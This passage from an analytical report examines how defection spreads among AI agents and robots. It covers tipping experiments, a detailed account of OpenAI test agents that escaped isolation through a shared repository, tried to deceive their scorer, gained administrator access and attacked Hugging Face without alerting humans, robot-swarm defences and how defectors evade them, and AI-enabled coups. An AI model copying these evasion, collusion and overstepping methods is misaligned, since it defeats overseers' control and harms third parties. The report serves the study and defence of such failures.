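| Random | 16.0% (1,600 agents) | 12.8% (1,280 agents) |
| Agents with the fewest neighbours | 34.9% (3,490 agents) | 15.4% (1,540 agents) |

On the most uneven network, the median number of agents an attacker needed was a sixth as large at the hubs as in random positions. Some conventions were much harder to overturn than others, which raised the mean for hubs to 9% of the population, or 900 agents. In 27 cases across the two networks and three positions, at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

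The three positions look almost the same if we count connections instead of agents. Each connection has two ends, so 10,000 agents with 8.64 neighbours on average have 86,400 ends. The 250 best-connected agents have about 55 neighbours each, so 260 committed hubs hold about 16% of the ends. The 1,600 randomly placed agents also hold about 16%. Most of the 3,490 agents at the bottom have only four neighbours, so they hold between 16% and 17%. In each case the population tips when about one in six of an ordinary agent's neighbours is committed.

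Passaro and colleagues do not report this calculation, and medians over such varied cases could agree partly by luck. But the calculation also works for two positions on the more even network, where the 1,540 agents with the fewest neighbours hold 12.9% of the ends and the 1,280 random agents hold about 12.8%. This suggests an assessor should ask what share of each agent's contacts a minority could supply. If the company's workers and reviewers may write only to the coordinator, the coordinator makes up 100% of every other agent's direct contacts despite being only 5% of the agents, and could change a shared habit alone.

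Tests in which every agent can meet every other may overstate how robust a population is. When committed agents were placed at random, a median of 28.8% of Phi-4 agents had to be committed to overturn the strong word if all could meet, but only 12.8% if each had four neighbours. Llama agents showed the reverse, needing 23.7% when all could meet and 30.7% with four neighbours. The expected order of the four networks, with the sparsest easiest to tip, held in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction.

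This kind of attack is also hard to detect by reading messages, because the committed agents send no malicious instructions and use a word that any agent may use. They succeed because of their position and persistence.

### Why the population can stay tipped

Removing a defecting minority stops it from recruiting more agents, but a population it has already tipped may not return to its old behaviour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues demonstrated this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw a list of the others' current opinions and chose which of the two opinions to support. It had no memory and did not see its own earlier choice.

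Two numbers describe how a model behaves in this test. The conformity β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and the bias h measures how much they lean towards opinion A when the group is evenly split. Let m be the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A is then

½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

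Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will usually end up supporting A. But if 94% of the others support B, the agent chooses A only 6% of the time. The group then stays at about 94% for B, because each agent that updates sees the others' majority for B. With a stronger bias of 0.3, the agent would choose A 9% of the time in the same situation. Support for A would grow a little with each round, until the whole group had returned to A.

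A majority for the opinion that the group would not normally choose can last only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. The same theory gives the number of committed agents needed to tip the group. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes 20 agents that always support B, added to 50 ordinary ones. That is 29% of the enlarged group, and they can leave after the group has tipped.

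In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification" to a group of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 had left. In another experiment, 225 committed agents opposed renewable energy. They outnumbered the ordinary agents by more than four to one, but the ordinary agents returned to their original opinion once the committed agents had left.

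A fixed minority could produce a lasting reversal in the group's opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In some cases, a minority of less than 10% was enough to change the group's opinion. Within each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more strongly than the smaller one, so newer models may not be safer in this respect.

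De Marzo and colleagues call the reversed states "misaligned", meaning only that a group supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The term does not imply that the original opinion was right or that anyone had trained the agents to hold it.

The agents needed no memory to keep the new behaviour, so an operator would achieve little by resetting them one at a time, because each would see the same majority as before. The operator would have to hide the majority from the agents or add enough agents committed to the old behaviour to tip the group back. Activity matters as well as numbers, because agents react to the opinions they see. A few agents that write most of the notes in a shared record could look like a majority.

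### Getting there in two steps

A population's habit may change in stages even when a minority can't change it directly. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass needed for every change from one word to another among eight emotion words, using policies from four models with a memory of three games. The critical mass depended heavily on the direction of the change. In populations based on a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could move the rest from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse change took more than 63% of the population.

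Because of such differences, changing a convention in two steps can take fewer committed agents than changing it directly. Suppose moving the 20 agents in the company from "run every test" to "skip the tests" would take 12 committed agents. Moving them first to "run only the tests for the changed file" might take four, and moving them from there to skipping the tests might take five. The same five agents could then bring about both changes. Even two separate groups would need only nine agents in total, which is still fewer than 12.

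In the experiments, some detours led to words that no minority could have established directly. But fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total of committed agents than the direct change. The useful detours relied on a few words that were easy both to establish and to replace, so a defender might be able to watch those words closely.

Sometimes the population does not have to adopt the intermediate word. In one case with a Qwen model, moving a population directly from "sadness" to "fear" required a minority of 17%. A minority of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise" and then switching to "fear". If the minority promoted "surprise" for too long, the population settled on it. In most populations, the minority could also stop promoting its word before everyone had switched, but in 3–13% of cases, stopping too early let a third word take over.

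### From words to rules

None of these four studies tested a rule that agents had learned in training, and there are good reasons to expect such a rule to resist change better than a word chosen in the naming game. In that game no word is better than another, and agents earn points only by matching. A worker that skips a required test may match its colleagues but still breaks an instruction and risks a faulty release. The experiments also left out much that might keep agents following a rule. De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents no task and no standing instructions on the topic. Flint and colleagues presented each agent as an outside observer advising a player, partly to reduce the chance that the models' safety training would affect the results.

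The renewable-energy case is the closest evidence that a strong preference can protect a group. If training gives agents a similarly strong preference for following a rule, a committed minority might change their behaviour only while it is present. That protection would still be incomplete, since a temporary lapse can be enough to release a harmful change. The evidence is also limited because choosing between two listed opinions is a poor proxy for following a safety rule.

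Penalties for breaking a rule do not always prevent tipping. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, distinguish conventions, which people follow because others do, from norms, which groups often enforce by punishing those who deviate. Their example of a norm is footbinding in China, where women with unbound feet were less desirable as wives. The practice survived for centuries, despite government efforts from 1665 to abolish it, then disappeared within about 30 years in the early twentieth century. When the penalty comes from other members of the group, it can change along with the norm. In the company, reviewers that had come to accept untested code might reject a worker's changes for taking too long. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a group is far from its tipping point.

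Critical mass applies only to behaviour that agents adopt mainly to match each other, not to shortcuts like the cheats in Vaid's experiments. An operator therefore also cannot treat a high critical mass as the minimum number of defectors needed to spread rule-breaking.

The results on words probably apply best where a rule leaves agents to settle something among themselves. Suppose the company requires a full review of every change except "minor" ones, but never defines "minor". If a few reviewers always call changes to the login code minor, the others may start doing the same. Changes to the login code would then stop getting a full review without any reviewer having to break the written rule.

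## How defection spread in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the defectors or set up the temptation. In July 2026 defection arose by accident, among agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep apart. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

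Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is by Wijk and colleagues of the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on what the agents wanted. Neither establishes how many of the 700 agents were loyal before they met the others.

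### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data. Under the instructions, retrieving the data any other way counted as a failure, so an agent that looked for another way was defecting.

Some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved by the permitted route, because ExploitGym's creators could not always tell whether a weakness was usable. Wijk and colleagues cite the creators' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model.

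OpenAI ran each agent on an isolated machine without direct internet access, which in effect kept the agents from messaging each other. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, which did not hide one user's activity from another. Agents discovered that they could leave notes there for others to read.

### The board that OpenAI had already cleared

Agents had used the repository this way for weeks. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked, and the next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. An internal team noticed the activity in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

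Heavy use by the agents brought the repository down on July 4. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access. It switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on July 7. A new board appeared at 16:01 UTC on July 8, about 19 hours after the first agents in the investigators' data started work.

No old messages remained from which the agents could learn about the earlier board. But OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board ran on an internal research model that had trained while the old one was in use. In terms of the contagion model, clearing the record removed one source of exposure, but every new agent running on the research model could still inherit the habit. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing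 data the agents should not have shared, had risen sharply. It believes the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, in which cooperating through an official tool helped agents succeed.

### From a request for help to a joint attack

At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that became the main one. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked any other agents for ideas. It did not know that other agents had started a different board hours earlier. The defection therefore had no single origin. Several agents running the same model and facing the same kind of problem found the same way around their isolation.

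Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many messages were so compressed that an outsider would struggle to follow them, yet agents new to the exchange often seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared enough context to understand one another because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work.

At first the agents mostly helped each other look for valid solutions, although they were not supposed to cooperate at all. By July 10 most messages were about how to deceive the scorer, the program that graded the tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers by a forbidden method, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They got this belief from the paper that describes ExploitGym, and agents on the board repeated it to newcomers. The belief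 was wrong, because OpenAI had not switched on any such check. It led hundreds of agents to join the attack when they could have passed by submitting the answers.

On July 10 an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read data from the company's servers, and another agent posted a version of the method that others could repeat. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack.

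Agents joined soon after a working method appeared, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat that had been accepted. The jump resembles a committed minority tipping a population, but the cause was probably different, because the attack was useful to an agent whether or not it matched its peers.

### Coordinators that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the main board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the second agent became the board's best-documented coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and 5% on July 11.

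The coordinator's influence went beyond its own messages, because agents that accepted an assignment often delegated parts of it. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. With a sample that small, the share among all the board's agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. Other agents persuaded one that still had a very large budget to agree to end its run early.

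But this coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis by AI agents identified eleven others as the attack's most important coordinators. Between July 7 and 13, the board carried about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas and 3,800 that explicitly coordinated work. Stopping any single coordinator would probably have achieved little, because another agent took on a coordinating role on July 13, after all eleven had stopped.

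The agents also developed rules for joint decisions that let one agent ask the others to hold off or veto a plan. These rules sometimes prevented clashes, but they were easy to undermine. One agent proposed a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Lamport and colleagues' basic solution also depends on recipients knowing who sent each message, and the agents could not be sure of this. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day, but at least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

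### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They used AI agents to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new participants. Most of these 100 agents had more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
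| To find a solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset their target program | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The classifier labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. OpenAI, like Fortune (2026) in July, instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts partly overlap, because records of earlier attempts could reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the classifications in detail. On either account, nearly all the agents expected to find something useful for their own tasks, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment.

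Peers could still affect an agent that did not list them as a reason. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning combines the two main explanations for the spread, a problem the agents shared and the example of other agents.

### Refusals, vetoes and silence towards humans

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another had stolen access that allowed it to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It held back from doing either but kept exploring. There may have been more refusals, since the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended.

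An agent could stop another agent's plan by objecting on the board. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the others to consent or veto. Agent 38148c, which had supplied the credentials for the attack, vetoed the email, saying it would be social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

Agents also warned one another about dangers to themselves. When one went silent after a risky experiment on its own machine, others posted on the board within about ten minutes, warning against repeating it, and agents became much more cautious about that kind of test. Warnings on the board could therefore change behaviour, as team-chat warnings did in Vaid's experiments. But Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent using the board to argue for calling off the attack.

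No agent alerted a human either. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some used the board instead, including an agent that found a private key in a log and asked the others to contain the leak.

### What "over 90%" refers to

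The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents count toward the total. OpenAI withheld the exact number it launched, but "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents on the main board by July 13 | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

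None of these percentages measures how often loyal agents joined the attack. The 3.5% is out of a group that includes thousands of agents that probably never saw the board, and the 58% is out of a group that includes some whose runs may have ended before the attack started. The 90% covers agents that had already spent hours on an unsanctioned board where most of the work was about cheating, so for them joining the attack was mostly a move from one kind of defection to a more serious one.

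GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board appear to have joined the attack less often than agents running the internal research model. Investigators searched for agents that had used the board and found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. They estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the attackers. That would mean about 35 of its 122 agents, or 29%, joined the attack, compared with 62% for the research model. These rates are rough because they come from rounded figures, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents may have had less time to join. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part on the board.

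### Recruits or agents already inclined to cheat

Most of the evidence suggests that agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. They usually found it while searching the repository for a way around an impossible task. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 22% that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents making honest progress had little reason to search the repository, so the board could rarely have led them to cheat.

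The board's early growth fits this explanation too. It gained its first 53 members in three hours, but only 23 more in the next three. If each new member had been recruiting others from a large pool of loyal agents, growth should have accelerated. Much of the later increase came when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11.

Agents also didn't need encouragement from peers to use someone else's credentials. On May 13, when the first board was barely a day old, a single agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI's review also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. This shared inclination, which many agents acted on separately, is a common cause in the sense used earlier.

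Contact with the board changed what agents did. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of three causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Agents abandoned other projects within hours of seeing a method that worked, and some gave up their own chance of success because others asked them to. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several goals that even a very long-lived agent would probably not have reached alone. One OpenAI researcher noted that agents trained to collaborate may have treated messages from peers as instructions.

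The case is therefore good evidence that defectors can draw one another into worse behaviour, but weak evidence about how easily they recruit loyal agents. This is mainly because the investigators found their transcripts by searching for contact with the board or signs of the intrusion, which left them without a comparison group. OpenAI could measure how many agents defect alone by giving them impossible tasks and no shared channel, and how many the board recruits by giving other agents solvable tasks and a board full of cheats.

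### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections in its commercial products, including the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the product instructions, and the system that reviews risky actions. The models may still have been able to refuse requests. Wijk and colleagues understood that neither was a "helpful-only" version, the kind that developers train to comply with almost any request.

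Security alerts fired on June 27 and July 5, but no system was checking these agents' chains of thought. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that giving a model the instructions and software of its commercial products can make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself. OpenAI describes them as a measure of one model's tendency, so they may not predict what happens when an agent finds a board full of other agents. If the number of attackers also fell a hundredfold, seven would still remain, and one agent was enough to find and post the credentials.

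Several people at OpenAI told the investigators that its models had tended to create improvised boards since May at the latest, and Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have set up such boards too. The boards were therefore not rare, although OpenAI calls the incident the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination of so many impossible tasks, very large budgets and a leaky shared repository may well be rare.

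The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which had asked for one of them. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give it as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later.

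There was so much material that the investigators also had to use AI agents for most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators caught several errors and expect that others remain. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that the agents under study had made while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The false entries the investigators found were all small and obvious, but they may have missed subtler ones. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motive.

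### What stopped the agents

The attack lost most of its participants at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven main coordinators were gone by early that day. The cause remains unexplained, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, because they had not been discussing a shared deadline and belonged to batches with different starting times. Interest in the attack was also fading because it had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Because so many agents stopped together, the data cannot show how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

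The remaining agents continued for another day. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, and some of them turned back to OpenAI's own repository, where they regained administrator access. A later group of agents found the board after July 13 and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on another internal model used material that earlier agents had left in the repository to restore administrator access again. Agents thus got the means to defect from a shared record written by agents they had never been in contact with.

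An alert about that activity led OpenAI to stop the tests on July 19, eleven days after the new board appeared. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. If the habit came from training, as OpenAI believes, this addressed a cause that clearing the first board on July 6 had left in place.

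## Defection among robots and armed units

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they ran on computers it controlled. A robot in a mine or a forest may be out of radio range when it defects, and its operator may have to rely on other robots to detect the defection. Those robots may not be able to tell either, because the robot that reports a blocked tunnel may be the only one that has been there, whereas several reviewers can read the same code. Robots can also obstruct each other, and an armed robot can do irreversible harm.

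Engineers study defection in robot swarms, which are groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours and have no central controller. They call any defecting robot, whether broken or hostile, a "Byzantine robot".

### When robots hear only their neighbours

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, simulated 20 robots that had to decide whether a floor had more black or white tiles. The floor was 66% white. The robots could exchange messages only within 50 centimetres, and they started evenly split between the two opinions. Between zero and nine of them were defectors, which always voted for black and claimed to be certain. Each run stopped when all the loyal robots agreed.

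Under one of the rules tested, each robot copied a random neighbour, and under another it copied the majority of its neighbours. With even a few defectors, the loyal robots agreed on white less than half the time under these rules. If the runs had continued, the swarm would always have ended up choosing black, because the defectors were a committed minority.

Strobel and colleagues then added a blockchain, a shared record that every robot copies and no single robot can alter. A program on the blockchain calculated each robot's next opinion from the recorded votes and permanently ignored any robot that voted differently. With this protection, both copying rules gave the right answer more than half the time for almost every number of defectors. The protection did little for a third rule, under which robots changed their opinion only if a neighbour claimed to be more certain. A defector that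 claimed complete certainty never had to change its opinion, so it never broke the program's rules. False confidence also defeated the system of Zheng and colleagues.

Short radio range makes it harder for robots to compare reports. In a later experiment with a range of 10 centimetres, eight robots in an arena of 3.6 square metres each had an average of only 0.24 others in range. An MSR filter has nothing to compare when a robot hears from nobody. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add in *Swarm Oracle* that such filters may fail when a swarm splits into separate groups, especially if defectors target particular neighbourhoods. A blockchain lets reports accumulate as robots meet, but the swarm has to wait for the reports to spread.

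### Putting a price on false reports

That later experiment used real robots and made false reports costly. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, had up to 24 robots estimate what share of a floor was white. The true share was 25%, and the defectors always reported zero. The defence works like this:

1. Every robot receives 20 tokens when the blockchain reaches blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these payments become rarer.
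2. A robot must deposit 40 tokens to submit a report.
3. The program averages the first batch of reports. In later batches, it rejects reports that are too far from the current estimate and averages the rest.
4. Robots with accepted reports get their deposits back and share the deposits of those with rejected reports.

If the program accepts 13 of 16 reports, the three rejected robots lose a total of 120 tokens, and each of the others gains about 9. Loyal robots can so keep reporting, while defectors soon have to wait for their next payment. A robot whose reports are all rejected has enough tokens for its first report at block 2, its second at block 8, and its fifth at block 512. Blocks appear at least 15 seconds apart, so it must wait more than two hours to send the fifth report and more than eight to send the sixth.

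With nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) defecting, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average would have been about 9.4 points too low. Only five runs used real robots for each number of defectors, but 20 simulated runs for each gave similar results. The defectors slowed the decision because the program took longer to collect enough valid reports.

### What the token defence assumes

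The defence needs a fixed list of members, so that one robot cannot pose as several, and a loyal majority to maintain the blockchain. It also relies on all loyal robots being able to measure roughly the same thing. In one simulated run, two loyal robots earned far fewer tokens than the others because their early estimates, based on only a few tiles, were inaccurate.

A loyal majority may not be enough if the first average is badly wrong. Suppose a share w of the floor is white and a share f of the robots report zero. The first average is about w(1 − f), so a correct report differs from it by about w × f, and the program accepts that report only if the difference is within its limit. Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 10. The results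 fit 10 better, because with nine defectors the first average would be 15.6%, and a 20-point limit would have accepted their reports of zero.

With a limit of 10 points, the defence should work on a floor that is 25% white as long as fewer than 40% of the robots defect. On a floor that is half white, it could fail once 20% do. This is a calculation, because the floor was 25% white in all the experiments. Zakir and colleagues found that the method failed when half of an eight-robot swarm defected from the start, even though every robot that joined later was loyal.

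Defectors that know the limit can also stay just inside it. Zakir and colleagues simulated defectors that reported 9 points below the current estimate, so the program accepted their reports. If a fixed share f of reports comes from such robots, the estimate settles about

9 × f/(1 − f)

points too low. With a third of the reports, the error is 4.5 points, which may be tolerable. But the error grows as more defectors join, and in a swarm that was open to new members, these robots undermined the defence.

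A robot can build up a good record before it defects. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) studied robots that train a shared model together. Some contributed good work at first to earn tokens that they could later use to manipulate the model. These robots consistently earned more tokens than the loyal ones, especially when there were at least three of them. Checking a robot's identity when it joins does not help, because the same robot may defect later. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) therefore recommends judging drones continuously and combining observations from several of them, since one drone may see too little of another to judge it.

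### Voting robots out

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with a vote. Each robot lists the members it suspects, and the program removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and receives at least five votes. New robots can vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten.

In the hardest test, 12 loyal robots were joined by newcomers that were all defectors. Two arrived at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more arrived each time the swarm removed a robot. Defectors reached as much as 80% of the swarm when newcomers had to contribute ten estimates, and 100% when they had to contribute only one. In the last 15 minutes, when no new defectors arrived, their share fell below a third under the ten-estimate rule but stayed high under the one-estimate rule, because defectors had gained the vote early and used it to expel loyal robots.

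Defectors who form a large majority can therefore be less dangerous than a smaller group that already has voting rights. The test used ten simulated runs per setting and one run with real robots, so the exact shares are uncertain. The vote also removed loyal robots by mistake. Three or more nearly identical reports counted as a sign of collusion, but loyal robots also give nearly identical reports once they have all measured the floor well.

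### Getting in the way

A robot can stop its peers from gathering information even if it sends no false messages. Pacheco and colleagues had 12 real robots find a red landmark and agree on its exact colour, with one to four defectors among them. Some defectors lied about which landmark mattered, some refused to vote, and some did both at different landmarks. Others blocked the other robots' cameras and shone blue lights.

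The robots never agreed on a wrong answer in the 160 trials with defectors. One or two defectors delayed agreement by less than 50%, but three or four delayed it sharply. Three or four blocking robots could form a wall in front of the red landmark once they reached it. Blocking robots delayed agreement about as much as robots that both lied and refused to vote, but they lost their influence more slowly because the token system penalises reports and absences rather than obstruction. A single defector could have the same effect as the wall in a passage only one robot wide.

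Obstruction is also hard to recognise from movement alone. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) points out that a robot's normal path depends on the area and on where the other robots are, so no simple rule separates a detour from sabotage. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots could report obstruction and vote on which robot caused it, but they describe physical attacks as an open problem.

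### Harm that comes before recovery

Swarms can recover from defection if they have time. Pacheco and colleagues also ran 400 longer simulations with four defectors among 12 robots, one more than the 3f + 1 condition allows. As the defectors lost tokens, the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements. These averages exclude five simulations in which the defectors instead gained more than 60% of the tokens.

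A failure rate of 1.25% may be acceptable for measuring colours, since the operator can measure again, but it would be much less so if each decision released a weapon. The token defence has a similar weakness, because it lets a defector make several false reports before it runs out of tokens. Armed robots need protection that works before the first wrongful shot, whereas these experiments mostly measured how well a swarm recovered from bad information.

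### How a small force wins a coup

The swarm results were measured, but the experiments above involved no weapons or unlawful orders, so the rest of this section is argument and uses invented numbers.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats military coups as coordination problems. Most officers don't want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A small force can win by making its success look certain, for example by seizing a broadcasting station and announcing that it already controls the country. Officers who believe the announcement stop resisting, and the force gains the control it claimed to have.

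The argument can be written as a simple choice. Let p be the chance an officer gives the coup of succeeding. Joining a coup that fails costs the officer L, opposing one that succeeds costs S, and breaking the oath to the constitution costs c either way. The officer joins if

p × S > (1 − p) × L + c.

If L and S are both 10 and c is 2, the officer joins when p is above 60%. Suppose 2 of 20 units start a coup and the commanders of the other 18 think it has a 50% chance of succeeding. All 18 oppose it. If a broadcast convinces them the chance is 70%, all 18 join, although none of them likes the coup any more than before. The broadcast matters partly because each commander knows the others heard it too.

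### Machines that do not fear losing

If punishment does not affect a machine's choices, L and S are zero and the condition becomes 0 > c, which does not depend on p. The machine joins if its instructions or training favour the coup and refuses if they oppose it, whatever it predicts other units will do. Singh's mechanism would therefore not work on it directly.

Expectations could still matter in other ways. Any people who command the machines can still fear being on the losing side. A machine instructed to obey the lawful government needs a way to identify it, and a false announcement that the president has resigned might deceive the machine. If its rules forbid firing on friendly forces, it may stand aside while a small group takes over, much like an officer who wants to avoid a civil war.

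A machine that feels no fear may still follow the group. The language models that De Marzo and colleagues tested followed majority opinion with nothing to gain, which is a reason to test whether armed machines are more likely to obey an unlawful order when they see others obeying it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine what follows if AI systems replace the people who could refuse to take part in a coup. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If machines do that work and obey the leader, this check disappears. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, which someone could build into a system without its other users knowing. If all 20 units ran on the same compromised model, one hidden instruction could turn all of them at once, and the plotters would have no loyal majority left to win over.

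### When a minority refuses

The same reasoning shows when refusal can prevent abuse. Suppose a commander orders 20 guards to fire on peaceful protesters, and each guard has a 30% chance of refusing. Whether refusals stop the shooting depends on how many guards the operation needs and whether they decide separately.

| Guards needed | Chance the order succeeds if each decides independently | Chance if all 20 are copies that decide alike |
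|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3.5% | 70% |
| 14 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 70% |

If the operation needs 18 of its 20 guards, three refusals are enough to stop it. Independent guards will almost always produce that many, whereas copies that always decide alike will stop the operation only 30% of the time. If the operation needs only five guards, independent guards will almost never stop it, but the copies still will 30% of the time. Real soldiers fall somewhere between independent guards and copies because they influence one another.

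Automation could weaken refusal by making decisions more alike and by reducing the number of people an operation needs. The attack on Hugging Face involved no weapons, but it is a real example of the second problem because it did not need the one agent known to have refused on principle.

A power to refuse also has drawbacks, since the three guards who can stop a massacre can also stop a lawful evacuation. Machines would also misjudge which orders are unlawful. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a machine refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Over 1,000 orders, it would refuse about 10 lawful orders and 0.9 unlawful ones on average, so only about 8% of its refusals would be justified. A defector could make this worse by sending false reports that make lawful orders look criminal.

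This low figure does not settle whether machines should be able to refuse orders. Ten delayed patrols may be acceptable if one refusal prevents a massacre, but ten refusals to shoot down incoming missiles could lead to many deaths. A machine that refuses by holding its fire can block an operation but cannot seize power by doing so. If it may also use force against commanders whose orders it judges unlawful, anyone who can deceive it about the law or the facts could use it to start a coup.

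## Designing and testing a system that keeps defection local

A wrongful shot or a deleted database may be impossible to undo by the time anyone notices the defector, so the most useful limits are those already in force when an agent defects. Because nobody knows in advance which agents will defect, these limits also slow down the loyal ones.

### Which agents can reach one another

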